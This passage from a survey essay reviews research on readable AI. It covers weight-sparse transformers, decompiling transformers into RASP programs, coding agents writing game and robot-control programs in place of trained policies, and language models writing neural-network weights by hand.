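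The experiment is a harsh test because it allowed only one sentence per latent and used a fairly weak reader. Even success wouldn't have produced plain code, because the reader was a neural network 50 times as large as the model it was helping to explain.

### Networks trained to be readable

It may be easier to train a network without tangled connections than to untangle them afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The models have a design similar to GPT-2's and were trained on Python code. After every training step, all but the largest weights in each part of the network are set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

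The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well, freezing everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its method is close to the one a programmer would use. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark comes next.

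Another circuit determines whether the network closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. When the researchers tested long nested lists, the network closed too few brackets. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had predicted this fault by reading the circuit, which is the benefit Segerie and Gédéon want from readable code.

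Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software and training methods could reduce this gap, but the researchers don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain each of three circuits, which the team had picked because they looked simple.

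*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined individual weights rather than chosen tasks. A program set a weight to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and prompted a language model to write a short Python function that identifies those places. A weight passed if restoring it only where the function applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The function also had to work reliably on new text.

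In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Sparse training therefore raises the pass rate considerably, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes. The test is also fairly lenient, because the function describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

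### Translating between programs and transformers

RASP is a programming language whose basic operations match the steps of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions in a text, another gathers information from them, and a third transforms the result at each position separately. For example, this program copies a string in which no letter occurs twice:

1. For each position, fetch the letter just before it.
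2. Find the position whose preceding letter matches the letter written last, and fetch the letter there.
3. Write that letter.

To copy "kqd", the program writes "k", finds the place in the original where "k" came just before, and writes "q".

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. These compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that they contain only the components the program needs and that each attention head makes all-or-nothing choices. Compilation therefore proves that a transformer can implement a readable program, but not that training produces such a transformer. Language models can also write a network's weights, but *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) found that the networks they designed were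 mostly programs in network form.

Going from trained weights back to code is harder. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do it in two stages, first rewriting a small GPT-2-style network as a RASP-like program that does the same thing, assuming one of the network's rescaling steps can be simplified. This program can be enormous because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. For networks that find the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network.

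The second stage deletes every line that the output doesn't depend on and replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple rules where it can. Both programs shrink to the same three lines, which count the letters and pick the most common one. Huang and colleagues consider a result a success if the short program matches the network's output on at least 90% of inputs.

They trained networks on strings of up to about 50 symbols and then tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, they obtained networks that handled the longer strings and could turn these networks into short programs. The copying program above is one of them. They also used artificial languages defined by simple rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks for 14 of these languages handled longer strings, and the method worked on nine of those. It failed on every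 network that couldn't handle longer strings.

This is the clearest case so far of learned knowledge becoming explicit code, and no human had to guess the algorithm. But each task had a short program to begin with, and some results, including the one for sorting, still contain a learned component that people have to interpret by looking at examples. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied, but they hope to find short programs for particular skills inside one. GPT-2 is a reasonable place to look, since the circuit for "Mary" includes heads that normally do the same job as the copying program. Simply giving the weights to a language model seems less promising. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 showed no sign of tracing the computation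 through small image networks.

### What the unexplained part might be

The part of a network that these methods miss may have structure that nobody has described yet, or it may have no description much shorter than the weights themselves. In the second case, moving it into code would gain nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider sparse models might separate features that are still mixed together, but also that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

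There is good evidence that current methods miss structure even when it has a short description. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on that data. Two common types of autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation but found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best type found 43%. Karvonen and colleagues studied networks trained on chess games. A simple formula recovered the board from the network's internal numbers with a score of 0.98, but the best autoencoders reached only 0.85.

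The errors autoencoders make on language models aren't random either. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of an autoencoder's error quite well from the activations, and larger autoencoders did poorly on largely the same passages as smaller ones. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a 67-million-weight language model, instead of its activations, into simple pieces. The model used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 pieces however many they allowed, which suggests that the method was finding something real. But they also found combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

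The evidence for the pessimistic view is weaker. The apparent floor of 18.6% is extrapolated from a curve and applies to one kind of description. The networks that Huang and colleagues couldn't turn into code are stronger evidence, because they were small, their tasks were simple, and the same method worked on similar networks that had learned a general rule. The networks it failed on had probably learned a collection of special cases. If most of a language model resembles them, expressing its knowledge as code could take a very long program, even if that knowledge has plenty of structure.

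Repeating Paulo and Belrose's experiment with longer explanations could help decide between these views. If the prediction error kept falling as the explanations grew, and came close to the original model's while the explanations were still much shorter than the weights, the missing part would be structure that people can write down. A recovered program that replaced the part of a real language model responsible for one skill, and worked on new text, would be even better evidence.

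A method's failure to find structure in a trained network is informative only if the method can find structure when it is there. Researchers can already compile a known program into a transformer and then adjust the weights until they resemble those of a trained network. If a method reliably recovered large programs hidden this way, but stopped making progress on real language models however long its descriptions became, the pessimistic view would be much more likely to be right.

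## Programs written by AI in place of trained policies

Decompiling starts from a trained network. A coding agent can instead write a program for the task directly, then test and revise it until it works. In 2026 several groups tried this on games and simulated robots that researchers normally use to train networks. Their results are the strongest evidence yet for plain code, because most of the finished programs run without a language model or any other large network.

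### Breakout, one edit at a time

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Weng, who maintains software for running such games, wanted a lightweight automatic player for testing and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write one without a neural network. The first program's score was mediocre, and the cause was unclear from the score alone. Codex might have misunderstood the controls, misread the positions or picked a bad strategy.

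*Learning Beyond Gradients* describes how Weng then asked Codex to run a whole cycle of experiments. Codex had to find out what each control does, write code that locates the ball and paddle, play full games and keep a log. It then studied the failures, edited the program and simplified it without lowering its score. Weng calls this process heuristic learning.

An early version scored 387. It was good at returning the ball but had stopped hitting new bricks. Further edits took it to 864, the highest possible score:

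| Score | Fault | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 387 to 507 | The ball was stuck in a repeating path | After a long spell without points, shift the paddle's target to knock the ball off course |
| 507 to 839 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such balls |
| 839 to 864 | Late in the game, the deliberate shift pulled the paddle away from the ball | Fade out the shift as the ball comes near, and allow for a one-step delay in the paddle |

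Each edit is a few lines long, and a reader can see which problem it solves.

This version read the ball's position from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Codex then replaced the memory reading with code that finds the ball and paddle by their colours in the picture. The new version also reached 864, after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against describing this as learning the game from pictures in 14,504 steps, since Codex had already worked out the strategy using the memory readings.

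### Walking, with and without a simulator

Ant is a four-legged body with eight motorised joints in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and it earns points mainly for moving forward. Codex first wrote a program that moves each joint in a wave, with the left and right legs out of step. This averaged 2,291 points. Using a more complex wave and correcting for drift off course raised the score to 3,162.

Codex then added planning. At each step, the program uses its own copy of the simulator to test dozens of small changes to its next few movements. It makes the first movement of the best plan, then plans again. The score rose above 6,000, which is within the usual range for trained networks. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,836.7 over five runs.

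These programs plan with a copy of the simulated physics used to score them, which an ordinary trained policy can't do when it runs. A real robot would have no perfect copy of its body and the ground to plan with. Before Codex added the simulator, the program for Ant had reached only about half its final score, although later changes to the gait also helped.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, did without the simulator at run time. Their language model writes a list of measurements, φ, such as the body's tilt, its speed or a regular beat. A random search then fits a table of numbers, W, that turns the measurements into a command for each joint:

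commands = W · φ(observation, time)

The program also limits any command that is too strong for the motors. A person can look up how much each measurement counts, much as in Stockfish's old scoring function. On HalfCheetah this method scored 3,959, a third of Weng's result. Some of its other scores are poor measures of walking. The controller for Humanoid, a two-legged figure, scored 473 even though it typically ended up slightly behind where it started, because the task gives points for every moment the body doesn't fall over.

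In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro code that described the observations, actions and rewards, but not how the world responds to an action. Its programs matched or beat the best trained network on 15 of 19 tasks, but walking was again difficult, and they did poorly on the MuJoCo bodies. On four tasks with a robot arm, the programs needed less practice than the networks did. In those tasks each action specifies where to move the gripper, whereas in MuJoCo it sets the force at every joint. It is far easier to explain in words where a gripper should go next than how much force a knee needs.

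### All 57 Atari games

Breakout might be an unusually easy case, so Weng ran the same process on the standard set of 57 Atari games. For each game, Codex worked three times from pictures and three times from memory readings, for a total of 342 runs, all without human help. On the scoring scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player.

After a million steps of play, the programs' median score was 0.32 from pictures and 0.26 from memory, both far above the scores of networks trained for as many steps with PPO, a standard method. After nearly ten million steps, the programs had reached 0.81 and 0.59, but two published sets of PPO networks had overtaken them, scoring 0.88 and 0.92.

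DeepMind's Agent57, a stronger method than PPO, beat the human baseline on all 57 games in 2020, though only after vastly more practice. Weng also points out that counting steps of play leaves out the computation Codex needed to read logs and write code.

The medians hide large differences between games. The programs did relatively well at Bowling, Skiing and Tennis, but PPO was much stronger at Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner.

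The most instructive failure was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to cross rooms full of traps and collect keys in the right order. One run reached 400 points, whereas human testers score over 4,000. Its program was a fixed list of 86 moves, each held for a set time, and it didn't react to what happened on the screen. It would probably have failed if anything in the room had been moved. Weng concludes that such games need programs with reusable sequences of moves, ways to recover from mistakes, search and long-term memory, since ordinary if-then rules can't easily express a long plan.

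### Letting the agent read the source code

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave Codex much more information by letting it read the source code of each simulated world, which defines how the world responds to every action and what earns a reward. Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra, then wrote a program, tested it and revised it. The finished program received only the observations that a trained network would get.

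The AI-written programs beat standard networks that learn by trial and error, without building a model of the world, on 15 of 16 tasks that allowed practice. The tasks included StarCraft battles, grid mazes and landing a spacecraft. Networks that do learn such a model beat the programs on four of the 16 tasks, including both versions of a two-legged walker.

One StarCraft battle pits three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and five Zealots, which fight at close range, against a slightly larger army. The AI-written programs won almost every time, and the standard neural network won about 6% of the time. The code uses two tactics that StarCraft players will recognise. A Stalker retreats when an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 units if the Stalker has just fired. All the Zealots rank enemy Stalkers by the same formula, so they tend to attack the same one without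 communicating.

The researchers also tested Codex without letting it try out its programs, so it had to work from the source code and recordings of earlier behaviour. In the table, 100 is roughly expert level, except for BabyAI, where scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Programs | Best trained rival on average |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 99.3 | 65.3 |
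| Steering a point through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking an ant through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen jobs with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

BabyAI is less a test of language than it appears, because its instructions come from a small artificial grammar. The source code contains that grammar, so Codex could write an exact interpreter. Its programs completed every test, even when Codex had no recordings to work from.

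Two of the nine sets of recordings account for about 70% of the gap in running and hopping. Both come from learners in the middle of training, so they mix good and bad movements. On recordings that included expert movements, the programs did about as well as the networks for two of the three bodies. In the hand tasks, which involve a pen, a hammer and a door, the best rival simply imitated the recorded movements. Eureka left this kind of hand skill to a trained network.

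Not all of these programs consist of rules, since Zhang and colleagues also let Codex fit statistical models to the recordings. For HalfCheetah, Codex had ten recorded runs and used kernel ridge regression, which computes an action mainly from the actions recorded in similar situations. The program scored 41.0, about the same as the recordings themselves. As with OLIFANT, a reader can inspect the stored examples, but they don't explain why the program makes any particular movement. The test shows that a program can copy a mediocre runner without a neural network, which is a smaller achievement than stating in code how to run.

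The source code mattered less when Codex could practise. Without it, Codex's average scores were lower on eight of the 16 tasks, higher on three and the same on five, and they still beat the standard networks on the same 15. On the kitchen jobs, where Codex couldn't practise, the programs' scores without the source code fell from 84.3 to 60.8 on one set of recordings and from 96.2 to 40.9 on the other, below the best trained network on both. Codex apparently needs either a description of how the world works or a chance to find out by experiment.

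Better language models have probably helped too. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, January 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write a 59-line program for landing the same simulated spacecraft. The program averaged 144 points, while a PPO network averaged 214. Zhang and colleagues' programs, written by GPT-6 Astra, averaged about 290, while their PPO networks averaged 228. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the model may not explain the whole improvement.

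### Opponents and hidden cards

Opponents make a game harder to program because the best move depends on what they will do. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, that language models often make illegal moves. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. The researchers had this model write code to check its moves, and the code blocked every illegal move in tests on 145 text games.

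The researchers then had the language model write programs that choose every move, so no language model takes part in the game. On 16 one-player games, including 2048 and blackjack, the programs earned an average reward of 0.870, while GPT-5.2, using a lot of reasoning, earned 0.844. The average slightly overstates how well the programs did, since GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the programs on three, with eight ties. But the programs cost almost nothing to run, while the researchers spent about $640 on the GPT-5.2 runs.

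Lou and colleagues didn't attempt this for two-player games because, they explain, a program would have to reason about its opponent, which often requires searching through possible moves during the game. Murphy (2026), one of the researchers, likewise says in the talk *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* that a fixed program struggles with strategy against other players.

The same group at Google DeepMind had already tried adding search in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). They gave a language model the rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. The model wrote a Python simulator that lists the legal moves, computes the result of each move and detects the end of the game. Each recorded move was used to test whether the simulator correctly predicted what happened next. The language model also wrote several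 functions for judging positions, which competed in a tournament to find the best. An ordinary tree search then used this code to choose moves.

For card games, the program also needs a function that guesses the hidden cards from what one player has seen. The tests check whether the guessed cards would have produced the same observations.

The resulting programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented for the test. Murphy calls gin rummy "just too hard" for the method. If the records never reveal the hidden cards, getting the code right takes hundreds of attempts.

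Of the readable systems so far, this one comes closest to AlphaZero as a learner, because it can use the same procedure to learn a new game from its rules. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weak opponent by AlphaZero's standards. The design also resembles the Go programs that AlphaGo surpassed, and nobody seems to have tested it against a strong specialist program.

Programs written by people are a tougher test. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University, with 1,920 archived entries as opponents. Each agent could read the rules, play a limited number of matches and study the replays. Claude Opus 5.5 came first in six games. It finished between second and fifteenth in the other six, which had 114 to 323 rivals each.

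In a game about mining and fighting, GLM-5.3, a weaker model, rose from 41st place to second. Its biggest gain came from spending its gold on two strong heroes instead of spreading it among many. Other changes dropped it back below 40th place, and it had to restore an earlier version.

The agents reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. But rule length is generally a poor guide to difficulty. Go has 125 rules by the researchers' count, fewer than any of the 12 games, and no readable program has come close to mastering it. Short rules may make a game easier for an agent to implement but not easier to play well.

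### A rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, produced the best-known AI-written readable program in practical use. It keeps a population of programs, uses language models to modify the better ones and scores the results automatically. Google applied it to the rule that decides which machine in a data centre should run a job. A poor choice can waste capacity, for example when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle.

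AlphaEvolve produced a formula a few lines long that compares a job's needs with each machine's free memory and processing power. Google DeepMind reported that the formula had been in use for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google's engineers chose it over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict.

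This result matters because the rule works outside a simulation and is an alternative to a trained network. But the rule combines only a few numbers that the data centre already measures, so the result doesn't show that a readable program could replace a network that does a much more complicated job.

### What the programs had to go on

Across these experiments, programs did best when their input consisted of named quantities and good behaviour depended on a few of them. The StarCraft programs received distances, health and unit types. Ahmed and colleagues gave their Atari programs a list of objects with positions and speeds. With that list, the programs did better in three of six games than PPO networks trained for 20 million steps.

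One edit made the Pong program aim for where the ball would be five steps later, instead of where it was, and react to smaller misses. Its score rose from −8 to 18, out of a possible 21. This edit is easy to write if the program has variables for "ball" and "speed", but nearly impossible if it has only a grid of coloured pixels.

Weng's programs took images as input, but the ball in Breakout can be identified by its colour alone. Their hardest visual test was VizDoom, a first-person shooting game. There the program identifies enemies and supplies by colour and brightness, then fights, collects supplies or explores. It averaged 557 points over ten runs, but Weng gives no trained network's score for comparison. None of the experiments used photographs or video of the real world, where the same object can appear in almost any colour.

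The programs' other great advantage is that they need very little practice, but this depends on whether the language model's earlier training is counted. To get through a maze with a locked door, Zhang and colleagues' programs needed 1,789 steps of practice, while the quickest trained network needed 400,000. But the network started from random weights, while Codex, which wrote the programs, started with what it had learned from its training text. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their own comparison intentionally asymmetric, because they wanted to know how far such knowledge can replace practice. Practice is expensive on a physical robot, so reducing it saves money, but in a fast simulator it may be cheaper to let a network practise.

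An experimenter also has to specify what kind of program is allowed, since a coding agent can write a neural network or even choose its weights. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), which applies Weng's method to controlling fluid flow, rules out neural networks so that people can inspect the program.

### A deep network wrote every program

Although a deep network wrote all the programs, they still show an alternative to deep learning, because whether a system is plain-coded depends on what it contains when it runs. The Breakout program plays without a network, and an engineer can check it without understanding GPT-5.4, much as people can check a proof without understanding the mind that found it.

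The objection is weaker because the models did more than copy published solutions. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that Gemini had reproduced a maze from public documentation, so they replaced it with one of their own. They also generated random grid worlds that could not have appeared in any training text. Gemini's programs did as well there as the best trained networks, though both failed on two of the five worlds. The programs estimated how the world responds to each move and then ran a textbook planning method, so Gemini supplied a general technique rather than a specific answer.

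Weng's walking program also uses rhythmic gaits, feedback and short-range planning, which engineers have long used. Weng thinks a person could write one or two of its parts, but would struggle to keep up with the code, logs, videos and failed attempts all at once in so little time. For tasks like this, Segerie and Gédéon seem right that earlier programmers were short of labour. The results are much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has the ideas. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that a model's human biases may keep its programs from far exceeding human ability. None of these programs has come near AlphaZero at Go or GPT-2 at predicting text.

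A program in use may also need revision by the AI that wrote it. Zhang and colleagues' maze programs were written for a view of seven by seven squares. When the researchers reduced the view to five by five, all four programs failed almost completely. After Codex revised them once, without any trial runs, they succeeded at least 98% of the time.

The repair didn't always work. A StarCraft program written for eight soldiers against nine won none of its battles after Codex adapted it for 27 against 30. A trained network would have needed retraining in both cases. But Segerie and Gédéon would keep the language model in a laboratory, so the program would need another revision and another audit after every such change in the world.

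## Networks whose weights an AI writes by hand

A coding agent's program differs from a trained policy in both its format and how it was made, so people may blame the format for failures that would come from writing anything by hand. Weight-space programming separates these two factors by having a language model write a neural network's weights directly, without gradient descent.

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT introduced the term on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of simplified Atari games, and it set every weight of a small network for each one. In studies of this kind, the model can print the weights as numbers or write a script that fills them in, but it may not train the network. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the scores next to those of networks trained with PPO for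 100 million and 500 million steps:

| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

The hand-written networks beat the less-trained networks in all three comparisons. Networks given five times as much training beat them at Seaquest and, narrowly, at Asterix. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra could probably do such things only because it had learned from people's earlier experiments.

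### A Go network that nobody trained

The most ambitious network in the post plays Go on a 9×9 board. Its 243 inputs record whether each of the 81 points holds one of the network's stones, an opposing stone or nothing. It has six layers of 512 units, followed by 82 outputs, one for each point and one for passing, for a total of about 1.48 million weights. The network plays the legal move with the highest output and does no search.

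The first version of Astra's network, written without seeing any games, won more than half its games against each of two small trained networks. In another run, Astra could test and revise the network's weights using up to 50 batches of 128 practice games. The resulting network beat a network of the same size that had trained on 20 million games, though Astra's network won only 55.2% of its practice games.

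Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Without seeing a game, Claude wrote a network that won 85% to 94% of its games against each of three trained networks. These opponents were much weaker than those in the original experiment. The largest had trained on only 0.71 million games, and it lost 42% of its games against a simple bot that captures stones when it can and otherwise plays almost at random. Claude's network won 89% of its games on average with no practice and only 90% after 50 batches of practice. Neither study reports a match against a strong Go program, so the results don't show how far these networks are from AlphaZero's strength.

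Claude used most of the network's layers to copy the position forward and to keep a running score for each possible move. Other units add to or subtract from that score when they detect a particular pattern. For example, you can capture an enemy stone that has your own stones on three sides and an empty point on the fourth. A unit can detect this pattern by adding up five inputs, one for each of these facts, and subtracting 4. If all five facts hold, the result is 1, and the unit outputs 1. Otherwise the result is zero or less, and the unit outputs 0. A script can repeat the unit all over the board.

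At most 2% of the weights in Claude's Go networks are nonzero. The fixed number of layers also limits what the networks can compute. The better versions check whether a chain of stones is about to be captured by passing a mark along it, one step per layer, so they run out of layers on long chains. A Python program would repeat the step until nothing changed. Claude reports that its networks recognise the danger only for short chains and can't judge whether a group will live or die.

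Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, looked for the point at which this approach fails. A language model wrote networks for ten games, and separate programs checked the moves, in six of the games for every position that can occur. Nim is the simplest. Players take objects from piles, and whoever takes the last one wins. If you write the pile sizes in binary, the player to move is lost exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. With piles of 3, 4 and 5:

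011
100
101

The middle column has a single 1, so the player to move can win by reducing the pile of 3 to 1. A network only has to check which move leaves an even number of 1s in every column, and the hand-written network for Nim plays perfectly.

In two chess endgames, the written networks found an immediate checkmate in 84.9% and 100% of cases, but succeeded in 0.57% and 9.13% when they had to play the endgame out against a defender. A program that used the same scoring rules but also looked two moves ahead, one by each side, won every game against the written networks.

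A network can store the right move for every position in either endgame, as Garrido Merchán demonstrated, so the limit isn't in what networks can contain. But such a network is just a table with no compact rule behind it. Trained networks can also absorb some of what search provides, as AlphaGo Zero's network showed when it played without search, but nobody has yet written weights by hand that do anything similar.

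### Programs in network form

Strategies for Go and Breakout are widely available online, so a model might have memorised them. Lehmann avoided this problem by using 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, in which a player works through levels on a grid of coloured cells. Each model could read the game's source code but not the levels reserved for the test. It then wrote a player in one of three forms: the 57,289 weights of a network whose design was fixed, a network of its own design, or a Python program. It could revise the player up to three times after seeing the results on the other levels.

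| Model | Weights for the fixed network | Network of its own design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

On the reserved levels, the written weights for the fixed network succeeded, on average, in 89% of attempts at easy games, 27% at hard ones and none at the single very hard one. The Python programs succeeded in at least 96% of attempts at every difficulty.

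The same model did worse when it wrote a network than when it wrote Python, which suggests that the network format isn't what makes deep networks capable. Lehmann found the reason by looking at the weights. In the networks that the models designed themselves, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and most of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form" because their weights encode logic. For instance, multiplying two signals that are each 0 or 1 gives 1 only if both are 1, which is the "and" of ordinary programming.

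A network in Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, is small enough to follow completely. It finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, A and B, by replacing them again and again with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 18 and 12, the pairs are

(18, 12) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0)

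and the answer is 6. Three units are enough for each step. One computes A − B, another B − A, both with negative results set to zero, and a third passes on A. Adding the first two gives the difference, and subtracting the first from the third gives the smaller number. The network repeats this block 1,000 times. Euclid described the method more than 2,000 years ago, and a programmer can write it in a few lines.

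Mehta and colleagues had Claude write networks for 13 such tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and all of the networks scored 100% on new examples. Claude then described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from only the description and the task. The rebuilt networks also scored 100%. So a network can be about as easy to explain as a program if its author had a program in mind.

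Lehmann suspects that models always work this way, solving the task as a program and then translating the solution into weights. Consistent with this, when each model had a single attempt, its network solved at least half of a game's test levels only if its Python program did too. But any format harder than Python might produce the same pattern.

Written networks also lack the main practical advantage of neural networks, which is that training can improve them. When Lehmann added random noise about one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights, success in the fixed network fell from 51% to 31%. The first few updates of ordinary training brought success close to zero. Like if-then rules, these networks can change their behaviour too abruptly for gradient descent to work.

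Networks with hand-written weights can still be useful where a machine is already set up to run a network, or where people want a controller they can rewrite without retraining. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes one such controller that steers a real tractor.

### The same network, trained

Lehmann also trained the fixed network on the levels the models had seen. The best training method reached 11% on the reserved levels, compared with 56% for the weights Astra wrote. The gap is largely due to a difference in information. Astra had the source code, which contains every rule and shows how the game draws each object. The training program had to infer the rules from 15 to 30 starting positions per game and what followed from them.

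The effect is clearest when the game's appearance changes. A trained network's success rate on levels it had practised fell from 92% to 13% when those levels appeared in a new visual style. The success rate with Astra's weights fell by only about one percentage point, because the game's code had shown Astra that colours and shapes could vary.

When Lehmann trained the network on positions from all the levels, including the reserved ones, it solved 90% of the test. Because the training included the test levels, this result isn't evidence of generalisation, but it does show that the network had room for much more skill than Astra managed to write into it. The writers couldn't fit all the rules they knew into the weights, while the training program made fuller use of the weights without having the rules.

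### Facts in a table

Unlike games, general knowledge has no rules that a model can read. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) uses school science questions with four possible answers. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each got ten sample questions and could choose any design. None of them chose a transformer. All three wrote facts as plain sentences, along with a script that turned each sentence into a row of a table.

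One of the test questions was "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", and the right answer was "hollow bones". Claude's first table handles it as follows:

1. A word list replaces each word with a concept, so that "bird" and "birds" count as the same thing. Rare concepts get more weight than common ones.
2. The program compares the question with each of 4,288 facts. "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly" matches on birds and flying.
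3. It compares each possible answer with the same facts, ignoring concepts that are already in the question. "Hollow bones" matches the same fact.
4. It multiplies the two matches, so a fact counts only if it has something in common with both the question and the answer.

This fact gives "hollow bones" a support of 70. The best facts for "larger feet", "bigger eyes" and "longer beaks" give those answers a support of between 13 and 22. The full program adds smaller contributions from other facts and has rules for words such as "not", but using only the best fact for each answer lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points.

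| System | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best small network trained from scratch | 3.3 million | 32.7% |
| Two-layer transformer written by Claude | Up to 4 million | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 270M, pretrained and fine-tuned | 268 million | 39.2% |
| Claude's first table | 0.9 million | 50.8% |
| Claude's table after five generations | 3.4 million | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and fine-tuned | 752 million | 82.1% |

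Guessing would score about 25%. The tables beat a pretrained model with about 80 times as many weights. They are also easy to correct. Deleting a fact from Claude's first table changed about one of the test's 3,530 answers. Claude did much worse when it had to write its knowledge into a transformer, where facts interfere with each other.

But the best table is still 28 points behind Qwen, and this time a lack of information doesn't explain the gap well, because Claude Opus 5.5 is a far stronger model than Qwen3.5-0.8B and could presumably answer nearly all of these questions itself. The table's score measures how much of that knowledge Claude wrote down in a usable form.

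The best table scored 62.6% on the easier part of the test and 37.8% on the harder part, which consists of questions that simple word-matching programs had got wrong. The gap reflects the limits of matching words, which finds a fact that somebody wrote down but doesn't work out what follows from several facts together, or recognise a familiar principle in an unfamiliar situation. Five generations of revision, at a total cost of $144, raised the overall score by less than four points.

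The table resembles a tiny Cyc that matches words instead of using logic. Unlike Cyc's staff, Claude could measure its progress by writing practice questions and running the table on them. When Ok and Lee forbade practice questions, accuracy fell by only about a point, so measuring progress doesn't seem to matter much at this scale.

Mehta and colleagues found a similar limit with other language tasks. Claude wrote a transformer that judges whether a film review is positive by looking for 1,515 word patterns, and counts positive patterns as negative when they follow a word such as "not". Claude's networks did clearly better than always giving the most common answer on three of four tasks, but failed at the fourth, recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing. Nobody seems to have written weights that predict open text as GPT-2 does.

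### Pictures

The gap is widest in vision. Ok and Lee also tried CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The written networks got 21% to 28% right, compared with 10% for guessing. Ahmed trained ordinary image networks with only about 127,000 weights to accuracies of 82% to 84% on the same collection.

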